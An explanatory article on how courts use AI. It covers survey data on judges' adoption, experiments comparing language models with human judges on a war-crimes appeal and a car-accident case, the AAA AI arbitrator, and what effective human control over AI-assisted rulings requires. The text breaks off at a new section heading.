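# AI-Assisted Judicial Decisions: Human Control, Steerability and Explainability

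## How courts decide cases and where AI comes in

AI-assisted judicial decision-making is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) by judges or their staff in deciding legal cases. It ranges from transcribing a hearing to proposing who should win. Judges in several countries now use such tools, mostly for minor tasks, and a few have written openly about trying them on larger ones. The effect of the tools depends on which part of a judge's work they are used for.

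### What a judge does

A case starts with a dispute that the parties could not settle themselves, or with a criminal charge. Each side presents evidence to the judge, argues for its reading of the law and responds to the other side. The judge, or in some trials a jury, then decides what happened, such as whether the driver ran the red light. Lawyers call this finding the facts. The law comes mainly from statutes, which legislatures pass, and from precedent, meaning earlier court decisions that later courts follow in similar cases. The judge applies the law to the facts, announces a result and usually gives reasons for it. A party who thinks the judge got it wrong can generally appeal to a higher court, whose judges review those reasons for mistakes.

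Many other officials apply rules to facts, and some already use computers to do it. In his speech *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026), the head of civil justice in England and Wales, explains why he sees judges as different. A government may use AI to calculate someone's pension, but a final judicial decision is that person's last chance to challenge the result.

Formalism and legal realism are two old, competing theories of how judges get from the law to a decision. Under formalism, judges decide cases by legal rules and precedent alone. Legal realism is the view that policy, morality and circumstance also influence judges, and perhaps should. Suppose a statute gives tenants thirty days to appeal an eviction, and a tenant files on day thirty-one because she spent the month in hospital. A formalist judge would dismiss the appeal because it missed the deadline. A realist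 would expect many judges to look for a way to hear it, and then to justify doing so by how they interpret the word "file".

Some evidence supports the realist's suspicion. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* recounts an April 2026 lecture in which the law professor Eric Posner described a study where human judges decided a war-crimes case with either a sympathetic or an unsympathetic defendant. The defendant's attributes influenced the judges, though only at the margins. Posner calls the gap between how judges justify decisions and how they reach them the "paradox of the official story". This gap matters for AI because a model that learns law from published opinions learns the official story and has no access to whatever else influenced the decisions.

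### Two kinds of tool

The older kind of AI tool in courts is the risk score, a statistical estimate of, for example, how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or reoffend. A judge sees the score before ruling on bail or a sentence. The developer checks which facts in past defendants' records, such as age or earlier convictions, were associated with bad outcomes, and turns the pattern into a formula. Someone enters the same few facts about a new defendant, and the formula returns a number or a label such as "high". COMPAS, a commercial product from the United States, is the best-known example. Such a score can be wrong, or unfair to whole groups of people, but its scope is narrow because it is based only on the facts entered.

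A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that answers written instructions, called prompts. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all run on LLMs. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next word in a stretch of text (strictly, the next fragment of a word). A training program compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word slightly more likely next time. After many billions of words, the model can plausibly continue almost any text, including a legal brief.

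Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material, such as questions with good answers or pairs of answers that people have ranked. This changes the model itself. A user can then prompt the model, without changing it, by typing an instruction and perhaps pasting in a contract or a witness statement. The model writes its reply one word at a time. Most products choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies.

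A system that produces likely text can also produce a plausible citation to a case that never existed, which lawyers call a hallucination. One US federal judge described a law clerk who finished a memo and then had an AI tool write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases in the AI's memo were fake. Legal research products reduce this problem by connecting the model to a database of real cases. But Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* that it is harder to stop a tool from misdescribing what a real case decided.

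### A ladder of involvement

Uses of AI in court range from the trivial to the alarming. We can sort them into six levels by how directly they affect the verdict, though the boundaries between levels are blurry.

1. Administration: the AI handles work around the case. Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, has described judges using it for transcription and for searching emails and files, according to Sargeant (2026), in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, a review for the Nuffield Foundation.
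2. Research: the AI looks for relevant law. One federal judge told Jaitley and colleagues of turning to it only with broad, open-ended questions, for a steer towards the right precedent.
3. Summary: the AI condenses what the parties submitted. In September 2025 a judge of the First-tier Tax Tribunal acknowledged in a published ruling that Copilot had helped, which no judge in England and Wales had done before. The judge had it summarise the parties' documents and, Sargeant writes, kept all the evaluative judgment.
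4. Draft: the AI writes some or all of the judgment. The clearest example is a bad one. In March 2026 the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a Quebec judge had used AI to write a decision, and that the decision cited fake case law. Lee (2026), in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, adds that Quebec's courts have since told judges not to draft their reasons this way.
5. Recommendation: the AI proposes an outcome, or something close to one, and the judge accepts or rejects it. Risk scores belong about here, since a judge deciding on bail will find it hard to read "high risk" as anything but advice. Vos also sees extensive use of AI to inform judges' decisions in China, Brazil and Argentina.
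6. Decision: the AI settles the matter. The nearest example lies outside the courts, in arbitration, where the parties agree to let someone other than a judge resolve their dispute. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI-driven platform for it, and Posner thinks AI may take hold there before it does in court. Vos expects machines to decide many routine court cases too, at first only where the parties consent.

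The upper rungs are mostly more dangerous, but the lower ones carry risks too. A summary has to leave things out, so whoever writes it partly decides what the judge will weigh. Another of the judges who answered Jaitley and colleagues repeated a colleague's story about an AI summary of a transcript that included a witness who had never testified. The story is secondhand, but a judge who read only that summary would have had no reason to doubt the witness and would have personally weighed the invented testimony.

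### How many judges use AI

The best data on judges' use of AI come from the US federal courts. Jaitley and colleagues listed 1,738 serving judges and drew a random sample of 502, with each type of court represented in proportion. In December 2025 they emailed the sample a short questionnaire about how often each judge used twelve products at work, from ChatGPT to the AI features of the legal database Westlaw. They got 112 replies (22.3%).

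About 62% of the judges surveyed use AI, counting anyone who reported using at least one of those products, even rarely. The university's announcement, Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), leads with that figure. The figure is accurate, but only 22.4% use any of the tools daily or weekly. Another 19.6% use them monthly and 19.6% rarely, so the total falls to 42% without the rare users. The remaining 38.4% answered "never" for every product.

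When the same judges then answered a question about tasks, 51% ticked "I don't use AI in my work". Fifteen of those judges had just reported using at least one of the tools, three of them weekly. Jaitley and colleagues put this down to oversight, infrequent use, or both. A judge who runs Westlaw's AI search every week may also think of it as using Westlaw rather than AI. The researchers deliberately left AI undefined, and they accept that judges may have read the term more broadly or more narrowly than intended.

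Judges reported using AI more for research and document review than for drafting rulings or deciding cases. Of the 110 judges who answered, 30.0% use it for legal research, 15.5% for reviewing documents, and 1.8%, or two judges, for drafting documents that go into the case file, such as orders and opinions. Five judges said they use AI to "inform decisions" and two to "make decisions". Two responses are too few to support a firm conclusion, but some judges may be using AI to decide cases.

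These figures may not carry over to the judges who didn't reply. The margin of error for a sample this size is about nine percentage points either way, assuming the people who answered resemble those who didn't. But AI enthusiasts may have been more eager to respond, or users more wary of admitting that they use it. Only six appeals judges took part. The judges are also an unreliable source on what others in their chambers do. While 39.8% said that others there use AI for legal research, several didn't know. One respondent doesn't use AI but has a spouse who does and shares the research findings.

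State courts, which employ most American judges, seem to be further along. *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), a survey by the Thomson Reuters Institute with the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), found that an overwhelming majority of its 116 respondents already used AI at work. About half of the judges and law clerks used it for legal research. Most respondents relied on public products like ChatGPT, whereas the federal judges tended to use specialist legal tools. The sample mixes judges with clerks, administrators and IT staff, and Thomson Reuters sells Westlaw, so the overall figure is at best a rough guide to judges' use of AI.

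A trend over time is even harder to identify. UNESCO (2024), the United Nations agency for education and culture, reported that 44% of "judicial operators" in a 2023 survey already used AI tools for work. More than 500 people in 96 countries replied, according to ITU's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary*. However, "judicial operators" is a wider category than judges, and the survey question was different.

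For NCSC's *Judicial use of generative AI*, researchers interviewed 13 state and federal judges for an hour each in October and November 2025. Several of these early adopters said they treat the AI like a judicial intern. According to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, they give it only questions to which they already know the general answer. This habit is sensible, but it also rules out the questions on which a judge would most want help.

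### A trampoline and the word "landscaping"

Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, faced such a question in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*. James Snell, a landscaper, had installed a ground-level trampoline with a pit, a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap. He then faced a claim that his negligence had caused a child's injuries, according to Pillsbury's *AI Tools Spark Debate Over Insurance Policy Interpretation*. His insurance covered "landscaping", which the policy did not define. The trial court decided that the trampoline was not landscaping and granted judgment to the insurer, and the Eleventh Circuit affirmed in May 2024, according to Bradley Arant Boult Cummings' *Using ChatGPT to Interpret Insurance Policies?*.

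The appeal judges reached the same result for a different reason. Snell had denied in his insurance application that he did any work on recreational or playground equipment, and under Alabama law the application forms part of the policy, so the judges did not have to settle the meaning of "landscaping". Newsom had already spent hours on that question, and he wrote a concurrence (a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result) to describe what he had tried. *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (Losey, 2024) reprints the concurrence with admiring comments, though its title rather overstates ChatGPT's role.

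Newsom first looked up "landscaping" in dictionaries, but the definitions didn't settle the question. If landscaping has to be natural, garden paths don't count. If it has to be for looks, then regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement doesn't count, though he had once done that himself and thought of it as landscaping. Photographs of the trampoline didn't look much like "landscaping" to him, but he couldn't say why, and he distrusted deciding by gut feeling. On a whim, he had a clerk ask ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. The reply described changing the visible features of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes" and listed paths, fences and water features among its examples. Because this matched his own sense of how people talk, he was wary of embracing it. They then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. ChatGPT answered that it can be, and Google's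 Bard gave a similar answer.

He argued that such answers deserve to be taken seriously because courts looking for ordinary meaning want to know how ordinary people use a word, and LLMs train on ordinary people's writing. One version of GPT-3.5 trained on between 400 and 500 billion words. The models can also distinguish from context between a "bat" that is an animal and one that is a piece of sports equipment. Dictionaries are opaque too, he added, since few readers know who chose the definitions or why. He conceded that the training text misses speech that never reaches the internet, and therefore some of the people who are least often online. His conclusion was "a pretty firm 'maybe'", and he returned to the idea in a second concurrence, *United States v. Deleon*. *Extraordinary Meaning* (Miller, 2025) discusses both concurrences.

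The two queries used ChatGPT in different ways. Asking what a word means is research, with ChatGPT standing in for a dictionary. Asking whether this kind of trampoline falls under the word puts the disputed question itself to ChatGPT, and the reply amounts to a recommendation. Newsom went from the first use to the second by typing one more line. He suspected the difference himself, and wrote that the second question might have been a mistake.

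In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber imagines a new country where people write the laws and a model called Judge.AI applies them. Any citizen can ask beforehand whether a planned act is legal and get the answer that will hold in court. He argues that textualists, who decide by the words of a legal text, must call this a utopia, because predictability is the only aim that really supports their method. The argument assumes that the machine works, which he asks readers to grant, and that predictability covers the other aims textualists profess, such as democracy and legitimacy, which many of them would dispute. A realist would object at an earlier step, because Judge.AI would predictably reject the appeal of the tenant in hospital.

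Most uses of AI in court are far more modest than Judge.AI, but they raise the same questions. What does it take for a judge to stay in control of a decision that AI helped shape? Who can direct a legal model, and how far will its decisions change as they intend? Are the reasons a model gives for an answer the ones that produced it? If models come to perform well but nobody can trust their explanations, will the public and the parties still believe that a court's decisions deserve to be accepted?

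## How well AI models decide cases

Whether a model decides cases well depends on what counts as a good decision, and lawyers have never agreed on that. The easiest thing to measure is accuracy on questions with settled answers. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) cites a test in which the best GPT model correctly answered about 70% of multiple-choice questions on the US tax code and about 90% of those on Treasury regulations. Researchers also measure how well a model predicts court decisions. Such predictions help lawyers advise clients, but a model that predicted judges perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes.

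To test a model as a judge, researchers have to give it a case file and ask for a decision. They can then compare the answer with what the law requires, or with what experienced judges decide given the same file. Real cases are poorly suited to this because most end without a published opinion, published opinions leave out much of the evidence, and the model's training data may include the outcome. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran therefore repeated two experiments that other scholars had run on US federal judges, with models in place of the judges.

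### A war-crimes appeal

The first experiment uses the war-crimes case that Posner described in his lecture. It adapts the real prosecution of Momčilo Perišić, who headed the general staff of the Yugoslav army during the wars of the 1990s. He had supplied Bosnian Serb forces that attacked Muslim civilians, and an international tribunal convicted him of aiding and abetting their crimes. The outcome of the appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes. Participants played an appeal judge and could affirm the conviction (let it stand) or reverse it.

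In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) varied the defendant and the precedent. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped to run a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. The precedent, an earlier decision by the same tribunal, held either that specific direction was unnecessary, which favoured affirming, or that it was necessary, which favoured reversing. Each participant saw only one of the four combinations (a 2 × 2 design).

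A formalist should respond to the precedent and disregard the defendant's character, which has no obvious bearing on the legal point, while a realist might respond to both. The design is imperfect because the precedents were persuasive rather than binding, so even a strict formalist could depart from them. Posner and Saran add that a judge could treat remorse as a clue to the defendant's intent, although no judge gave that as a reason.

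Thirty-one federal judges took part, and each had an hour. Law professors, surveyed separately, expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant. Spamann and Klöhn detected no effect of the precedent, but the affirmance rates for the two defendants differed by 45 percent. They later ran the experiment on 91 students from elite American law schools, and *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) reports the opposite pattern. The students followed the precedent, and the defendant's character made little difference to them.

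Posner and Saran then gave the case to GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model when they began, 25 times in each condition. The table shows how often each group affirmed the conviction. The percentages are calculated from the differences and effects they published. They use corrected data for the judges because three had voted to reverse while giving reasons for affirming.

| Precedent favours | Defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
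|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirming | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Affirming | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Reversing | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Reversing | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

GPT-4o and the judges differed most in the first row, where the law favoured conviction and the defendant was likeable. GPT-4o affirmed the conviction in all 25 runs, while most of the judges reversed it. In the other three conditions, the model and the judges were 4, 3 and 16 percentage points apart. The 31 judges were spread over four conditions, so each percentage for the judges is based on a handful of people, but the gap in the first row is large enough to be statistically significant.

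The lower half of the table fits less well with the description of GPT-4o as a judge who "applies precedent correctly". The model affirmed in 49 of 50 runs when the precedent favoured affirming, but also in 38 of 50 when it favoured reversing. The precedent had some effect, but the model followed it in only 61 of 100 runs. The students did slightly better, at about 66% if each condition counts equally, and the judges followed it about 42% of the time. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o is biased towards affirming because appeal courts uphold most decisions and the model learned from text that reflects this. The judges were twice as likely to uphold the sympathetic man's conviction when the precedent favoured reversing it than when it favoured affirming, an anomaly that Posner and Saran tentatively attribute to the small sample.

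Some of the study's limits concern its comparison of GPT-4o with human judges. GPT-4o could not take in the whole file, because the trial judgment alone ran to about 164,000 words. Posner and Saran had the model summarise the judgment and the precedent, then decide from the summaries, whereas the judges could open the full documents. Also, 100 runs of one model are not equivalent to 100 judges. They show how consistent GPT-4o is on this file but provide little evidence about AI judges in general. GPT-4o was not very consistent. When Posner and Saran later repeated the experiment with the same settings, 24 of the 100 outcomes changed. The overall pattern remained, but an individual defendant could have received a different result.

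*Judges in the Lab* later tested 299 judges from seven countries, including the United States, on an international criminal appeal, again varying the precedent and the defendant. Precedent had a barely detectable effect, so the original 31 judges were not unusual in giving one earlier decision so little weight.

### Newer models on the same appeal

Posner and Saran reran the appeal fourteen times, using seven models at two temperatures each. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. For each rerun, they calculated how far the model's affirmance rate was from the judges' and from the students', averaged over the four conditions. The model was closer to the students in twelve of the fourteen reruns, and the other two were both GPT-4.1.

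The newer models were still closer to the students than to the judges, but they had changed a lot since GPT-4o. GPT-4o was on average 21 points away from the judges and 11 from the students. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 58 to 60 points from the judges and 33 from the students, so it didn't closely resemble either group. Its results were almost the same as those of a model that always followed the precedent, which would be about 58 points from the judges and 35 from the students. Gemini 3 Pro therefore seems to be strictly formalist, while GPT-4o was only partly so.

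The results for sympathy were less clear. Several newer models could read the full documents, and half of their reruns showed some effect of the defendant's character. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro was *more* likely to uphold the sympathetic man's conviction. The change from GPT-4o's results seems more likely to come from differences between the models than from differences in what they read. Posner and Saran suggest that the earlier summaries left out the details that made a defendant likeable, but this is hard to reconcile with their own account of the materials. Those details appeared only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word.

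How closely GPT-4.1 matched the judges depended heavily on its temperature setting. At one temperature it was 7 points from the judges, the closest match in the study. At the other it was 25 points away and affirmed more often when the precedent favoured reversal than when it favoured affirming.

### A car accident and a damages cap

Critics of the first study pointed out that American judges rarely hear war-crimes appeals. Posner and Saran's second study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a much more ordinary dispute. It came from *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), which had tested it on 61 federal judges.

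Beatrice Parker is badly hurt in a car crash while her friend Gary Rodgers is driving. A court values her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. She would get all of it under Nebraska law, but at most $250,000 under Kansas law at the time. They live in one of these states and crash in the other, so the judge has to decide which state's law applies.

Which state's law applies depends on where the case is heard. Under Wyoming's rule, the court applies the law of the place of the accident. South Dakota has a standard, a test that calls for judgment, under which the court applies the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both parties lived. They varied the court, the place of the accident and which party was more sympathetic (a paramedic, say, rather than a drug dealer). This made eight conditions,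 each designed to have one legally correct answer.

GPT-5, then OpenAI's latest model, received the whole file at once and answered correctly in all 200 runs, 25 per condition. The judges had 50 minutes, and 52% of them answered correctly. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 showed a significant sympathy effect.

Of the 61 judges, 32 (52%) were correct. Under Wyoming's rule, 10 of 13 were correct (77%), and under South Dakota's standard, 22 of 48 were (46%). Many more judges had the South Dakota version, whereas GPT-5's runs were split evenly. Weighting the eight conditions equally for the judges as well raises their score to about 61%.

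The bigger problem is that 26 of the judges' 29 "errors" came under the South Dakota standard, and Posner and Saran doubt that it has only one right answer. Under that standard, judges consider where the injury and the careless conduct happened, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. South Dakota's highest court had applied the law of the parties' home state in two earlier cases, but the lawyers for the other side had reasonable grounds for arguing that those cases were different. One judge who chose Kansas law pointed out that the crash, the car rental and the medical treatment all happened there. If that reading was permissible, the judge made no mistake, and the fairest comparison is the Wyoming one, where GPT-5 was right in all 100 runs and the judges in 10 of 13 cases. The gap remains but depends on three judges, two of whom cited a public policy exception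 to avoid the Kansas cap.

Any room for judgment the standard leaves doesn't excuse all the South Dakota judges. In 14 of the 26 opinions, they reasoned that the parties lived in different states because Rodgers had moved after the crash. The legal test is where the parties lived when the accident happened, so these opinions relied on the wrong date.

The judges may also have disliked the cap. If they had all followed the law as the experiment defined it, 46% would have applied the cap, but only 31% did. The sample is too small to prove a bias. But the gap was wider under South Dakota's looser standard than under Wyoming's rule, as one would expect if judges were using the looser standard to give an injured woman full compensation. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019, soon after the experiment, ruling that it interfered with the right to a jury trial.

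Other models' scores were mixed:

| Decider | Legally correct, as the experiment defines it |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it applied the law of the parties' home state every time, which was always right in South Dakota and always wrong in Wyoming. The same model had come closest to the judges in the war-crimes appeal. GPT-4.1 did much worse than the older GPT-4o, so a court could not assume that an upgrade would improve its results.

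GPT-5's perfect score could mean that the original study was in its training data. Posner and Saran checked by asking it where the materials came from. It failed to identify the source, and several times it confidently attributed the materials to Cass Sunstein, a different law professor. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model can be trained on a text and still be unable to identify it.

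### Bail, where the outcome can be checked

Some legal decisions rest on predictions that can later be partly checked against outcomes. New York law, for example, required judges to decide bail solely on the risk that the defendant would flee, which can be checked for defendants who are released. In a 2018 study that Posner and Saran discuss at length, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues built a risk score from the information available to the judge at the bail hearing. They estimated that relying on its predictions could cut the number of people jailed by 41.9% without any increase in crime.

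Even this check is incomplete, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But the researchers had a target set by law and outcomes to compare with it. Neither of the Posner and Saran experiments has anything similar.

Posner and Saran think the bail result can be read in two ways. A formalist can take it as vindication. The judges did worse partly because many of them also considered public safety and the seriousness of the charge, which the statute had deliberately excluded. A realist can answer that these judges were softening an overly narrow statute, and that such adjustments help keep the public's confidence in the courts. Most states tell judges to weigh several factors in bail decisions. When judges must balance, say, a defendant's liberty against a neighbourhood's safety, better prediction helps with only part of the decision. Few important disputes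 depend on one measurable quantity, as bail decisions did under New York's law.

### No answer key in hard cases

The real Perišić case is a hard case in the strict sense, because competent experts disagree on the legal question and there is no agreed right answer. The trial judges convicted Perišić in 2011. The tribunal's Appeals Chamber overturned the conviction in 2013 because the prosecution had not proved specific direction. In 2014, within a year of that ruling, the same chamber held in another case that specific direction was not necessary. A researcher can hardly mark a participant wrong for siding with either ruling.

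Researchers therefore have to use a substitute for the right answer, and the same decisions rank differently depending on which substitute they choose. If the benchmark is following the precedent in the war-crimes appeal, Gemini 3 Pro comes first, then the students, then GPT-4o, and the judges come last. If the benchmark is agreement with the judges, GPT-4.1 at one of its two temperatures comes first and Gemini 3 Pro comes last. If the benchmark is agreement with the students, GPT-4o and o4-mini do best and GPT-4.1 falls to near the bottom.

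Agreement with judges is the usual benchmark for legal AI, but it has another weakness. *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* challenges the common assumption that a system could replace a judge if it gave the same decisions and justifications. That would be true only if nothing else that courts produce mattered.

### A better judge, or a law student?

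In their working paper, *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) called GPT-4o "a formalist judge, not a human judge". The published version instead calls it "a competent judge" and leaves open whether it is better or worse than the human judges. In a *Washington Post* opinion piece, excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, Jason Willick describes the choice as one between the judges' "manifest fallibility" and "their superior wisdom", and suggests that these may be the same thing.

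The argument for the model is that a man's charm should not determine whether he is legally a war criminal, and that two people with identical claims should not get different sums because they drew different judges. Many judges would agree. In *Cyber-U*, Cynthia Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge in Missouri, discusses the experiment with the law professor Nancy Rapoport. Norton says that if the law and evidence compel a result that will make a bad precedent, "I will hold my nose and do it." She might then add a footnote saying that she dislikes the result, or urge the higher court to reconsider. She may well be right about herself, but the judges in the war-crimes experiment also gave only legal reasons for their decisions, and none mentioned sympathy.

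The argument against the model is that rules sometimes produce results that almost nobody wanted, as the appeal deadline did for the tenant in hospital, and a judge can prevent this by occasionally bending a rule. Judges also differ from one another, and Posner and Saran think this variety may be valuable in itself and hard for one model to copy. If every court used the same model and it handled some type of case badly, it might do so everywhere, with no dissenting judge to show the alternative. Posner and Saran also could not get GPT-4o to depart from the precedent by telling it to decide like a realist.

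They also have a more direct argument, which they think decisively refutes the idea that the model is a better judge than the professionals. GPT-4o decided like the law students, so if it is the better judge, law students must be too, and hardly anyone believes that. "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner asked his lecture audience, according to the University of Chicago Law School.

Most people wouldn't want students as judges, but that is a weaker argument against the students' decisions here than it seems. Students would make poor judges mainly because of tasks the experiment didn't include, such as running a trial or deciding whether a witness is lying. The experiment gave everyone agreed facts and tested how they applied the law to them. Students are graded on this for years, and they could easily be better at it than a judge who has an hour to spare and no background in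 war-crimes law. Insisting that the judges must have done better assumes that reversing the likeable man's conviction was good judgment, which is the point in dispute.

The newer results weaken the argument further. It depends on the model closely resembling the students, and Gemini 3 Pro differed from them by 33 points. The car-accident study had no student group, but experienced judges in it made a plain mistake about where the parties lived, so not every departure from the law reflects wisdom that students lack.

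Part of the argument still holds, because the students and judges differed in which documents they opened and how they wrote their reasons, as well as in how they voted. Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, review the wider research and conclude that lay people mostly behave very differently from expert judges on specifically legal tasks. Years of judging seem to change how people decide. Some of that change is probably useful, and a model trained mostly on what judges publish may well miss it. But experience can also teach people to trust their instincts too much, and neither experiment can separate this effect from the useful one.

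Posner and Saran can imagine AI deciding low-stakes disputes in which the rules apply mechanically and people broadly agree that they should, with human judges reviewing the results. Wyoming's rule for car accidents is the sort of law they have in mind, and the evidence for the newest models is also strongest there. Starting with South Dakota's standard would be much riskier, even though GPT-5 scored 100% on both.

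## What it takes for a judge to remain in control

A judge has formal control over an AI-assisted decision if she has the legal power to reject what the AI proposes. She has effective control only if she also has the information, time, skill and independence to notice when she should reject a proposal, and actually does so. A judge who approves forty AI drafts in an afternoon quite possibly has no effective control over any of them, even though she has the legal power to reject each one.

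*AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines a way of judging in which an LLM helps write the opinion while the judge "retains ultimate epistemic control", roughly control over what the court takes to be true and why. A power of veto is easy to confuse with this control, but does not secure it by itself.

A judge has the information she needs only if she can see the evidence and arguments themselves, including whatever the AI left out, and knows that AI was used. She also needs enough time to consult the file and enough skill to have decided the case without help. To be independent, she must be free to disagree with the AI without being penalized, and she must not let its answer determine hers before she has formed her own view.

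Even a judge with all of this may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can be detected from how she handles bad drafts, but not from her overall rejection rate, because a judge in full control who receives only good drafts will reject none of them.

### Summaries, drafts and recommendations

Suppose a tenant sues over damp, and page 212 of the file is a letter showing that the landlord knew about it in March. If an AI summary omits the letter and the judge reads the summary instead of the file, she will miss it. She then lacks effective control, even if she reads carefully, knows housing law thoroughly and distrusts computers.

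*AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, by Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, reports on focus groups held in 2025 with 12 UK judges. One judge, who had tried Copilot on a set of documents, "wouldn't be confident using it to summarize something that I didn't already know". The American early adopters likewise ask AI only what they roughly know already.

Whether a judge who signs an AI draft is in control depends on what she did beforehand. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas for over 20 years, sometimes has AI draft a ruling in an area of law he knows well, but only after he has prepared and decided the case, according to Minnesota Lawyer (2026). Another judge could sign an identically worded ruling after reading the draft before deciding the case and finding it reasonable.

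Suppose a court lets judges reject an AI recommendation but requires them to explain each rejection in writing. The rule discourages judges from rejecting recommendations on a whim and gives an appeal court something to review. But it also means that rejecting a recommendation takes an hour when accepting it takes a minute, so a judge with a long list of cases will feel pressure to accept. The judge keeps formal control but has less of the time and independence that effective control depends on. The court could also require written reasons for accepting, though a busy judge might have the AI write them.

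### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association launched a more elaborate arrangement in November 2025, an AI arbitrator for construction disputes between two parties who both agree to use it and argue entirely on documents. The association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* sets out the steps. The parties submit their claims and evidence, then check whether the AI has summarised their submissions accurately. The AI analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with citations to the record. A human arbitrator, trained by the association, reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the award.

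The parties' check is an improvement on the damp case, because the tenant would probably notice that her best letter was missing. Leaving out disputes that need witnesses also helps, since nobody has to judge from a transcript whether someone is lying. Because both sides have consented, it seems fair to hold the process to a lower standard than a court that can send people to prison.

The human arbitrator's independence is the weak point, because the first opinion he reads on who should win may well be the AI's. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitration Explained*, he receives issue summaries and AI-generated analyses before the draft award. The association stresses that the draft is only a recommendation, which establishes formal control. To judge effective control, we would want to know how often arbitrators change the winner or the sum, and whether they were right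 to. American Arbitration Association (2025) advertises time savings of 20–25% and cost savings of at least 35%, but those savings are possible whether the review is careful or cursory.

### Two rulings that skipped review

In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. His order misquoted the law and listed people unconnected to the case as litigants, according to The Washington Times (2025). He replaced the order and at first blamed "clerical errors". He later disclosed that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "as a foundational drafting assistant", and called the posting of the draft "a lapse in human oversight", according to TribLive.

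Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in a securities case that same summer. The defendants' lawyers had written to point out quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions, and statements that their clients denied making. The opinion also said that courts in earlier cases had refused to dismiss claims that they had in fact dismissed. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed these errors in a letter demanding an explanation. Neals answered that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and without telling anyone.

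According to Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors in US court rulings* (2025), both judges wrote that the rulings had not gone through their chambers' usual review. If so, the episodes show little about how well judges check AI drafts. They do show that formal control does little on its own, since each judge could have rejected the draft, yet each ruling went out in his name. In Neals's chambers the first condition failed, because he apparently didn't know there was any AI output to check.

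Litigants caught the mistakes, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*, and they could do so because anyone can look up a quotation. If the drafts had cited real cases correctly but weighed the evidence badly, the losing side would have had only an ordinary ground of appeal, and perhaps nobody would have asked about AI.

### What judges do with risk scores

The best evidence on how judges respond to AI advice comes from studies of risk scores. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews such studies in bail, sentencing and parole and concludes that the scores have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

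In one laboratory experiment, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. In another, advice made people more accurate, but still less accurate than the algorithm alone. A pooled analysis of 22 observational studies found small reductions in jailing and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

The strongest study is the first randomised field trial (n = 1,891), which tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score that American courts use before trial. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see it. The 70% is hard to interpret by itself because judges would have reached many of the same decisions without the score.

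Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges rely too heavily on scores. In Virginia, the influence of the recommendations on sentencing declined over time. But effective control requires more than independence, because judges can ignore advice for bad reasons. The Virginia judges tended to depart from the score towards longer sentences when the defendant was Black.

A study of 62 bail judges found that some outperformed the algorithm, though *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* (Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman) reports that only around 10% did. These judges were less likely to release people charged with violence against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were too ready to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which predicts misconduct poorly. This suggests that the typical judge with a risk score has plenty of independence but not quite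 enough skill at knowing when to override the score.

### Judges with a chatbot

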